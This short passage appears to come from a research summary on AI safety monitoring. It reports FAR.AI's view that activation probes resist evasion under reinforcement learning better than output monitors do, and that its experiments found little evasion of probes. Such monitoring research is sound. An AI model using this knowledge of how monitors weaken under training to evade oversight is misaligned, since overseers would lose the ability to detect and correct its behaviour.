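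A detector that passes all these tests may not stay reliable, because training a model against a monitor can weaken the link between evidence and behaviour that the monitor relies on. The FAR.AI team expects probes on activations to withstand typical reinforcement learning better than monitors that read outputs. It argues that this training puts less pressure on internal representations than on outputs, and that suppressing representations tends to damage a model's abilities. In its experiments, the team found surprisingly little evasion of probes.
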